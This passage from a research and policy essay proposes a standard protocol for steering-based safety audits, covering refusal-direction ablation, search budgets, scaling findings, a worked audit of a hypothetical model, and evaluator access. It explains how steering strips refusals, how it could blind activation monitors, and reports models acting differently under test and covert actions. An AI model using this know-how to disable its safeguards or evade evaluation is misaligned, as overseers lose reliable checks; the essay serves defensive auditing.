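| 14B | 25% | 75% |

The hand-picked setting makes the 1.7-billion-parameter model look more than three times as steerable as the next larger model. Most of that difference disappears when each model gets a suitable setting. The two columns come from different sets of concepts, so the exact differences between them don't mean much, but the contrast in stability is hard to dismiss.

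The layer chosen for each of the five models was about 80% of the way through. An auditor still shouldn't use that depth for refusal, because random directions damage refusal more in the middle layers than in late ones. The auditor has to choose the layer separately for each behaviour, on prompts that won't be used for the final result.

Studies also differ in which tokens they steer. A vector added to 500 answer tokens has many more chances to change the result than one added to a 20-token question. Korznikov and colleagues steer both the prompt and the answer but skip special tokens, such as the one that opens a turn, because skipping them made the text more coherent. Li and colleagues say in one passage that they add their vectors to the prompt tokens, and in another that they add them to the positions after the prompt. Another team would have to resolve this discrepancy before repeating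 the work.

The number of steered layers also affects the comparison. Added vectors accumulate in the residual stream, so adding a vector of length 5 at each of ten layers can bring the total to 50. The reported strength would be 5 whether testers steered one layer or ten.

Steering results also depend on the vector's direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) computes concept vectors in five ways, including difference in means and two kinds of regression, and scales them to length 1. The scaled vectors can still point in different directions and work better on some models than on others.

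The method used to make a steering vector can change which model appears easier to steer. Fan and colleagues steered each model towards 150 concepts, such as answering in capital letters or taking on a persona, and used a judge model to check whether each answer showed the concept and still made sense. With difference-in-means vectors, steering succeeded 18.7% of the time on Qwen3 1.7B and 16.1% on Llama 3.2 3B. With vectors made from a classifier's weights, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Qwen and 18.4% on Llama. These averages cover all the steering strengths the team tried, many of which were too weak or too strong, so the range of strengths may explain part of the reversal.

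### When refusal has several directions

A model that still refuses after ablation of one refusal direction may have a stronger safeguard, or it may represent refusal along more than one direction. Li and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) and Pan and colleagues (2025) as arguing that refusal has several dimensions.

Suppose Model C marks every harmful request with a 4 in the first entry of its activation, and later layers trigger a refusal if any entry is above 1. A fraud request and a weapons request both give (4, 0), harmless requests give (0, 0), and the refusal direction is (1, 0). Ablating this direction changes (4, 0) to (0, 0), so the model complies with both harmful requests.

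Model D uses the same rule for refusing but marks fraud as (4, 0) and weapons as (0, 4). With equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests, the difference in means points along (0.71, 0.71). Ablating that direction from the fraud request leaves (2, −2), and the model still refuses because 2 is above 1. An auditor who tried only this direction would report that Model C failed and Model D passed. But an attacker could defeat Model D as completely by ablating both entries, and losing two dimensions out of several thousand might do little harm to the model's other abilities.

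If a model still refuses harmful requests after the auditor ablates one direction, that proves little about the safeguard as a whole. The auditor learns more by measuring how the harmful compliance rate changes after ablating one, two, four or more directions, with the same number of unrelated directions as a control. Testing each kind of request separately also helps, because Model D would comply only with fraud requests if the auditor computed the direction from those requests.

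### How hard the auditor looked

Once auditors test many directions, luck starts to matter. Suppose 1,000 directions all have a true harmful compliance rate of 10%, and an auditor tests each one on 100 requests. The number of harmful answers for each direction has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

If one developer tries ten steering directions and another tries 1,000, identical models will appear to have different worst cases. Assuming every answer is independent, the highest result will typically be about 15% with ten directions, 18% with 100, and 20% with 1,000. The highest of 1,000 results will usually be a little over three standard deviations above the average.

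The auditor can remove most of this error by picking the best direction on the first 100 requests and reporting its rate on another 100. The rate falls back to about 10% if the direction's lead was luck, but stays higher if the direction really is better than the others.

A larger search will also find directions that are truly stronger, so the auditor needs a fixed search budget as well. Trying four directions at five depths and five strengths gives 100 settings, or 10,000 answers on 100 requests. Every model should get the same number of settings, much as Hossain and colleagues gave each fine-tuning attack 40 trials per model. Choosing depths as fractions of each model's layer count keeps the search from favouring models with fewer layers.

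A comparison can be unfair even if every model gets the same number of trials. Fan and colleagues found that steering toward some concepts went from having no effect to producing incoherent text within a small range of strengths, while other concepts had a wide useful range. Five evenly spaced strengths might miss the useful range in one model and land in it several times in another. Giving every model a second round of trials near its most promising strength would help.

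Fan and colleagues also trained a predictor to classify the strength as too low, about right or too high from the first few tokens. It scored about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts it hadn't seen, and it found near-optimal strengths with a small fraction of the usual computing. With such a tool, an auditor can search much further using the same amount of computing, so a fair budget should limit both computing and the number of settings.

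Comparisons between models should also account for how researchers found each steering direction. Directions optimised to produce a particular result can be stronger than those computed by averaging activations, but *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* found that the success of optimised directions varied widely.

The auditor should report both the average and the worst case because they measure different risks. Suppose each of 1,000 directions breaks Model E's refusal 10% of the time, while in Model F ten directions break it 80% of the time and the other 990 never do. Model F's average is only 0.8%, so it is probably safer for a customer who steers it for a harmless reason. But an attacker who can search for the most effective directions could break Model F's refusal 80% of the time, compared with 10% for Model E.

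### One setting for every test

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, designed a benchmark around some of these precautions. They ask whether steering is reliable enough to use in a product. For each method, they fix the layer and the vector, try a set of strengths on separate calibration questions, and choose

α* = the α that maximises Quantile(APC₁(α), …, APC_J(α))

where APC is the average probability of the target answer on each of J calibration sets, and the quantile is fixed in advance. If two strengths score about the same, the researchers prefer one whose neighbours also score well over an isolated peak. They then keep α* unchanged for all the remaining tests.

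A method has to pass three tests: it must change the intended behaviour, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changes. For the third test, Ding and colleagues divide the probability of the target answer under the changed prompt by its original probability, and use the worst result instead of the average. For refusal, one method on Llama 2 13B and one on Gemma 7B kept nearly the same share of their effect on average, 94.9% and 95.1%. Their worst results were 64.0% and 82.8%, so only the Gemma result passed.

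The worst results came from encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Across the four models and two methods in the main results for hallucination and refusal, the probability of the target answer then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51. A model that couldn't decode the question and chose between two answers at random would give about the same probability, so the steering may have been working as before. Running the models on the encoded questions without steering would help to settle this.

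The ratio can also make an ineffective method look reliable. For hallucination on Qwen2.5 7B, one method had a target probability of 0.51 both before and after encoding, so it kept 100% of that probability. But the unsteered model's probability was already 0.46, so the method had little effect to lose. Ding and colleagues' first gate is meant to catch such cases.

An auditor could adopt the fixed setting and the separate calibration questions but should change the rule for choosing the steering strength, α*. Ding and colleagues maximise control first and test capability afterwards, so a method can fail the capability test at α* when slightly weaker steering would have passed. An auditor should instead choose the strength that gives the most control within the capability-loss limit. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that one setting can't show the whole trade-off between strength and side effects.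 Their tests are also all multiple-choice, on models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about long harmful answers from a frontier model.

### Whether larger models are easier to steer

If larger models were reliably easier to steer, auditors could use small models to estimate a minimum risk for their larger successors. The most prominent evidence for this is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News. It found across hundreds of concepts that "newer, larger models are more steerable". Newer models also differ from older ones in training, so this finding alone doesn't show that size is the cause.

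Pythia, a family of open models in a range of sizes, offers a cleaner comparison. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the 160-million-parameter model to 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The average steering effect grew about 3.4 times. Both measures levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters. The count is less direct than the measured effect because it comes from a score that predicts steering success, but the two correlate strongly.

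*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found, by contrast, that the peak effect of contrastive activation addition shrank as model size increased across three Llama 2 models. The researchers suspect that the additional computation in larger models outweighs the vector's effect. They fitted an exponential curve to the decline, but three models are too few to show that it fits better than other curves. Steering away from refusal also worked better than steering towards it in all three models, perhaps because safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum.

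Wu and colleagues' corrected results fall between these findings. With relative strengths and separately chosen settings, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The trend could still be fairly strong, because at the top of that interval the effect would rise by about 3.3 between the smallest and largest of the five models, compared with a total effect of 4.9 in Qwen3 32B. In a separate test of larger models, the effect was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B and 4.5 in Llama 70B. This suggests that model family can matter more than size, although the search for settings in these models was coarser.

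Steering a model to believe something false may get harder as models get larger. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test of steering Gemma 3 models to call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths, but larger ones became incoherent before they did. This matters for steering evaluation awareness, where the auditor also wants the model to believe something false. However, the test used very few questions and a simple kind of vector, and the author suspects that well-known facts are unusually hard to override. A model's guess about whether it is being tested may be easier to change.

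AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* suggests that a model's size may also affect how it responds to steering. Researchers used sparse autoencoder features to steer Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models toward unrelated subjects. Larger models more often acknowledged the error and then gave a more relevant answer while still being steered. AE Studio calls the evidence preliminary because it tested few models.

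These findings are compatible, since a larger model may represent more concepts in a form that steering can use and may also recover better from steering. An auditor couldn't infer from either effect how refusal changes with model size at equal capability loss. Until that is measured, a result from a small model is poor evidence about a large one.

### Reasoning, experts and filters

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives steering more tokens to act on, but it also gives the model more chances to correct a mistake. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* applied its method to reasoning models, but that doesn't show how reasoning changes the effect of steering. Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so an auditor could steer the same model in both modes and compare the results. The auditor would also need to decide whether harmful instructions count if they appear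 in the reasoning but the final answer is a refusal.

In mixture-of-experts models, steering can also change which parts of the model run. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of the usual one, and a router selects a few for each token based on the activation. Suppose the router scores two experts 2.00 and 1.90 and picks the higher. Steering that adds 0.025 to the first score and 0.10 to the second gives 2.025 and 2.00, so the choice stays the same. Doubling those additions gives 2.05 and 2.10, so the router picks the second expert instead. Because the response to steering could jump at particular strengths, the auditor should test closely spaced strengths and record how often the choice of experts changes. The studies by Wu, Fan and Ding and their colleagues all used models without experts, so their findings about scales and settings may not apply to these models.

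When a model has external filters, such as the classifiers around Claude Fable, it is necessary to report the rate of harmful answers both with and without them. If a steered model gives harmful answers to 60% of requests and a filter catches 95% of those answers, the system's rate is 3%. A competing model with no filter and a steered rate of 10% is less safe as a product but safer if the weights leak.

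Auditors have to measure the filter's accuracy on steered answers, since these may look different from the text it learned to recognise. If it catches only 80% of them, the system's rate is 12%, and the ranking of the two products reverses. Steering can also interfere with a filter that reads the model's activations instead of its text. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* found such monitors more accurate than models that judge the output directly, so developers have a reason to use them. Steering the activations that a monitor reads may disable the monitor along with the refusal, so an auditor should check how often the monitor still catches harmful answers when the steering is applied after the layer it reads.

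## What a standard test would specify and who could run it

Auditors could agree on how to run and report a steering test long before they agree on what score is good enough. The protocol below is a proposal based on the problems described so far, and nobody has tried it as a whole. Its numbers are starting points that a pilot study might well change.

### A candidate protocol

| Part of the test | What the auditor fixes in advance |
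|---|---|
| Claim | Removal, margin or dependence, and the result that would count against it |
| Behaviour and requests | One safety behaviour; separate requests for making vectors, choosing settings and the final test; harmless requests of similar form |
| Directions | Difference in means, ablation of several directions at once, and one optimised method |
| Strength | Vector length as a share of average activation length, with the layers and tokens steered |
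| Search budget | The same number of settings and the same computing for every model |
| Controls | Random vectors, 19 unrelated contrasts with the same search budget, the reversed vector, and a reference model that steering already defeats |
| Capability-loss limit | A 5% relative drop on tasks with long answers |
| Judge | A judge model, checked by two people who don't know which vector produced each answer |
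| Repetitions | Three complete runs, each with new prompts for making the vectors |
| Results | Counts of harmful, safe and incoherent answers in every condition |

A standard test would specify the claim first, because the claim determines the rest of the test. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations similarly says the most useful reports specify the claim behind the test set-up. To test the removal claim, the auditor should also fine-tune the model. For the margin claim, the auditor needs a set of held-back prompt attacks, and for the dependence claim, a separate measure of what the model believes.

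The reference model lets the auditor detect a broken set-up. If a bug in their code stops the vector from reaching the model, every model will look robust. An auditor who can't make the reference model fail should fix the set-up before reporting anything.

### One model from baseline to finding

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model called Heron and argues that Heron's refusals will prevent misuse. The auditor tests the removal claim. Without steering, Heron gives harmful answers to 3 of the 300 requests in the final test, or 1% (95% interval 0.3% to 2.9%).

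The auditor then tries 100 combinations of direction, layer and strength on a separate set of 100 requests. The best combination produces 58 harmful answers. On the final 300 requests, it produces 144, or 48%, so the earlier 58% was probably partly luck. The auditor runs a separate search of 100 combinations for each of the 19 unrelated contrasts.

| Condition | Harmful / safe / incoherent | Harmless requests refused | Capability score |
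|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 / 297 / 0 | 12 of 300 | 80.0% |
| Best refusal vector | 144 / 141 / 15 | 3 of 300 | 78.1% |
| Refusal vector reversed | 0 / 288 / 12 | 171 of 300 | 78.8% |
| Strongest unrelated vector | 36 / 249 / 15 | 15 of 300 | 77.5% |

The 20 searches require 200,000 answers, 95% of them for the unrelated vectors. An auditor with limited computing power could reduce that number when testing the removal claim, but not when testing the dependence claim.

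Steering may lower Heron's capability score by at most 4 points, which is 5% of 80. On the capability test's 1,000 problems, it turned 61 right answers wrong and 42 wrong answers right, so the score fell by 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference is about √(61 + 42) / 1,000, or 1 point. The 95% interval for the loss therefore runs from roughly 0 to 3.9 points, just within the limit. With 300 problems, the auditor couldn't have been confident that the loss was within the limit.

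Two people then label a sample of the answers produced with the refusal vector. The judge flagged 90 of the 100 answers that they consider harmful and 6 of the 100 that they consider harmless. The corrected rate is

(0.48 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) = 50%

with a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%, once the auditor includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Repeating the whole procedure with new prompts for making the vectors gives corrected rates of 44% and 55%.

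Working in a secure setting, experts check the accuracy of 40 of the harmful answers and find 27 substantially correct. Steering therefore produced harmful answers that were also correct for about a third of the requests (roughly 25% to 43%). The auditor might report:

*Someone with Heron's weights can get harmful answers to about half of these requests (42% to 58%), and correct ones to about a third, with little loss of ability. The search covered 100 settings. Nineteen unrelated vectors with the same budget reached at most 12%. A more determined attacker may do better.*

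A test of the dependence claim could easily give a less clear result. Suppose Heron misbehaves in 8 of 800 alignment scenarios without steering and in 32, four times as many, when the auditor suppresses its evaluation awareness. Suppose also that three of the 19 unrelated vectors produce more than 32 cases. The suppression vector then ranks fourth out of 20, and a vector with no special effect would rank at least that high one time in five. The auditor should report this result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

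### Why reporting can come before a pass mark

The counts in Heron's table can be published even if nobody knows what score is safe. Other kinds of evaluation already have reporting templates that a steering standard could copy. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to propose a checklist covering the auditor's identity, the scope and methods of the test, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviews the results. Developers could add this information to their existing system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. A similar comparison for steering would at least show which developers leave out their controls or the size of their search.

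A pass mark is much harder to justify. Suppose a standard required a harmful compliance rate below 5% under steering. An auditor testing 300 requests could conclude this with 95% confidence only if the model gave at most eight harmful answers. But the result depends on how hard the auditor searched. A model that gives eight harmful answers when the auditor tries 100 steering settings might give 60 when the auditor tries 10,000. A pass mark would therefore reward developers for hiring auditors who search less, unless the standard also fixed the search.

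The right threshold also depends on the claim. For removal, a threshold on refusal alone makes little sense when fine-tuning defeats nearly every open model. A limit on what an attacker gains would be better, such as how much more the attacked model helps a novice than models that are already public. Testers can't set a pass mark for the margin claim until there is evidence that steering results predict whether new prompts will succeed. For dependence, researchers need to know how often a steered model's misbehaviour matches its behaviour in real use. They can currently check this only in models known to behave differently in tests and in real use, such as the one Hua and colleagues trained to use type hints.

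### What a bad result should change

Heron's developer should estimate the risk of release as though Heron never refused, using the best attack the auditor found. If Heron then offers an attacker nothing that existing open models don't, publishing it may still be reasonable. If it does offer something new and dangerous, the developer could keep the weights private and sell access through an API, or train a new version without the dangerous material. Training Heron to resist the auditor's vector wouldn't be enough, because the hardened Llama models showed that a model can resist ablation and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

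For a closed model, whose customers can't steer it, the same result isn't a good reason by itself to stop a release, but it strengthens the case for spending money to protect the weights. The developer should also search harder for prompts that work in the request categories where steering worked best, and test whether its external filters catch the steered answers.

A closed model that fails a dependence test is a bigger problem, because the developer can no longer rely on the good behaviour it saw in other tests. The developer then needs evidence from more realistic scenarios or monitored use, and may need it before its own staff use the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise inside the company, long before release, and that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the incident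 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An auditor who steers only the finished model may therefore detect a problem several months too late.

### Who can change the activations

To run a steering test on a closed model, an outside auditor needs the model's weights, a restricted interface that can alter activations, or a placement inside the company. Access to the model's text is much more common. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

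The UK AI Security Institute has worked under similar limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. They addressed evaluation awareness by making the tests more realistic. On ordinary coding tasks, the most accurate model could tell their simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

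The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The team found no sabotage but acknowledged that evaluation awareness makes this result harder to interpret. Steering might have helped here. The institute did steer GLM-5, but anyone can download that model's weights.

Some experiments on a model's awareness of being tested need less access than steering does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method requires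 permission to edit the chain of thought but not the activations. However, it can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time and spoken awareness 0.8% of the time.

For this reason, Apollo Research asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an evaluator run the model with steering on. If a developer steers against evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool. This request is hard to object to in principle, but access to the developer's vectors wouldn't be enough for the protocol above. Evaluators would also need unrelated vectors of their own to tell whether the developer's vector has an effect that unrelated ones don't.

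With a better interface, the auditor would submit pairs of prompts, and the developer's server would compute the vector and return only the steered text and a few summary measurements. The weights and raw activations would stay with the developer. The auditor would also need to check that the server had applied the vector. One simple method is to submit pairs of English and French sentences and see whether the model starts writing in French. This shows only that the interface works for that vector, so the auditor should mix such checks in with the real tests.

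The developer could also read the auditor's scenarios and train on them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines safeguards that protect both the developer's model data and the evaluators during remote evaluations. A steering interface needs both kinds of protection.

### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch models during training and talk to staff. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. These evaluators could presumably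 steer a model if employees can, though the announcement doesn't make this clear.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. The first agreements, which the company announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, look narrower. They cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, so they are the most likely of the four groups to have the access that steering requires. But their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

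ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. A checkpoint is enough for a steering test if assessors can run the model with their own software. Assessors who can only send prompts can't steer the model, even if they have early access to it.

Critics think the agreements break Altman's promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors have no access to the company's internal messages, and Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the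 choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. These limits matter less for steering tests than for a review of the company's conduct, because an auditor can measure a refusal vector without reading internal messages. The auditor would still need to talk to engineers to learn whether the developer trained against it.

The right to publish may be harder to secure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could say, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text. Under Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable,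 and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. A steering standard could make the right to publish easier to secure by listing what is never confidential: the claim, the counts, the capability loss, the number of settings and the results of the controls.

### What official rules and guidance ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring steering tests. As Apollo Research describes it, the code requires developers to evaluate the most capable models rigorously and to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Under the code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations and gradients "as appropriate". A steering test could help a developer meet these requirements, but Apollo doesn't describe any obligation to run one. The code apparently leaves open what "state of the art" access means, since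 Apollo wants governments to spell it out.

In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

Official guidance on evaluation is more useful for reporting a steering test than for designing one. The best practices for automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, mostly concern capability tests and don't cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent researchers. It describes them as consistent with the NAAIMES document and with NIST-800-2,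 guidance from the US standards agency. A steering protocol would fit naturally in an appendix to such guidance, and governments could adopt one without first agreeing on a pass mark.

### How a standard could go wrong

A developer that knows which steering vectors the auditor will use can train its model to resist them. This isn't always bad, because a model that keeps refusing under steering may be safer. To check whether the resistance is limited to those vectors, the auditor can make some new ones after the developer has finalized the weights. If Heron's successor gives harmful answers to 4% of requests with the published vectors and 45% with new ones, the developer has trained for the test. If both rates are 4%, the improvement extends at least a little beyond the published vectors.

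Training against an awareness vector is more worrying. The model could learn to represent tests in a way the vector no longer affects, so its behaviour would stay the same but the auditor's tool would stop working. Developers should keep these vectors, and the scenarios used with them, out of training. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders routinely examine checkpoints, training data and reward signals to look for scheming, and the same inspection could show whether steering tests had been used in training.

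Publishing a closed model's vectors would help attackers only if the weights leaked. For an open model, keeping an ordinary refusal vector secret offers little protection, because attackers can easily make their own. A vector that took 10,000 trials to find is more valuable to attackers, so auditors have good reason to withhold it. They could instead publish the results and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the vector but changes if anyone alters it. A second auditor with secure access could then repeat the test and confirm that it used the same vector.

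The hardest risk to avoid is that people may take a passed test as proof of safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that evaluation results are informative beyond the settings tested. Early failures to break a system can also be misleading. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's AI testing centre found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to attackers. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

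Auditors can word a pass more carefully, for instance as "no failure found in 100 settings", and withdraw it when the developer retrains the model. They can also measure how often their test misses a problem. Suppose other researchers plant hidden weaknesses in 20 models and the test finds 12 of them. If the auditor thought a new model had a 50% chance of such a weakness, a pass should lower that to

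(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

assuming that a model without the weakness always passes. That is useful evidence, but far from proof. The figure is also only as good as the planted weaknesses, which may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Redwood Research argues that neither auditing games, in which auditors look for a problem that someone has planted, nor current capability tests strongly support claims that an alignment assessment is reliable. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it concluded that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase its risk, though it was only "moderately confident".
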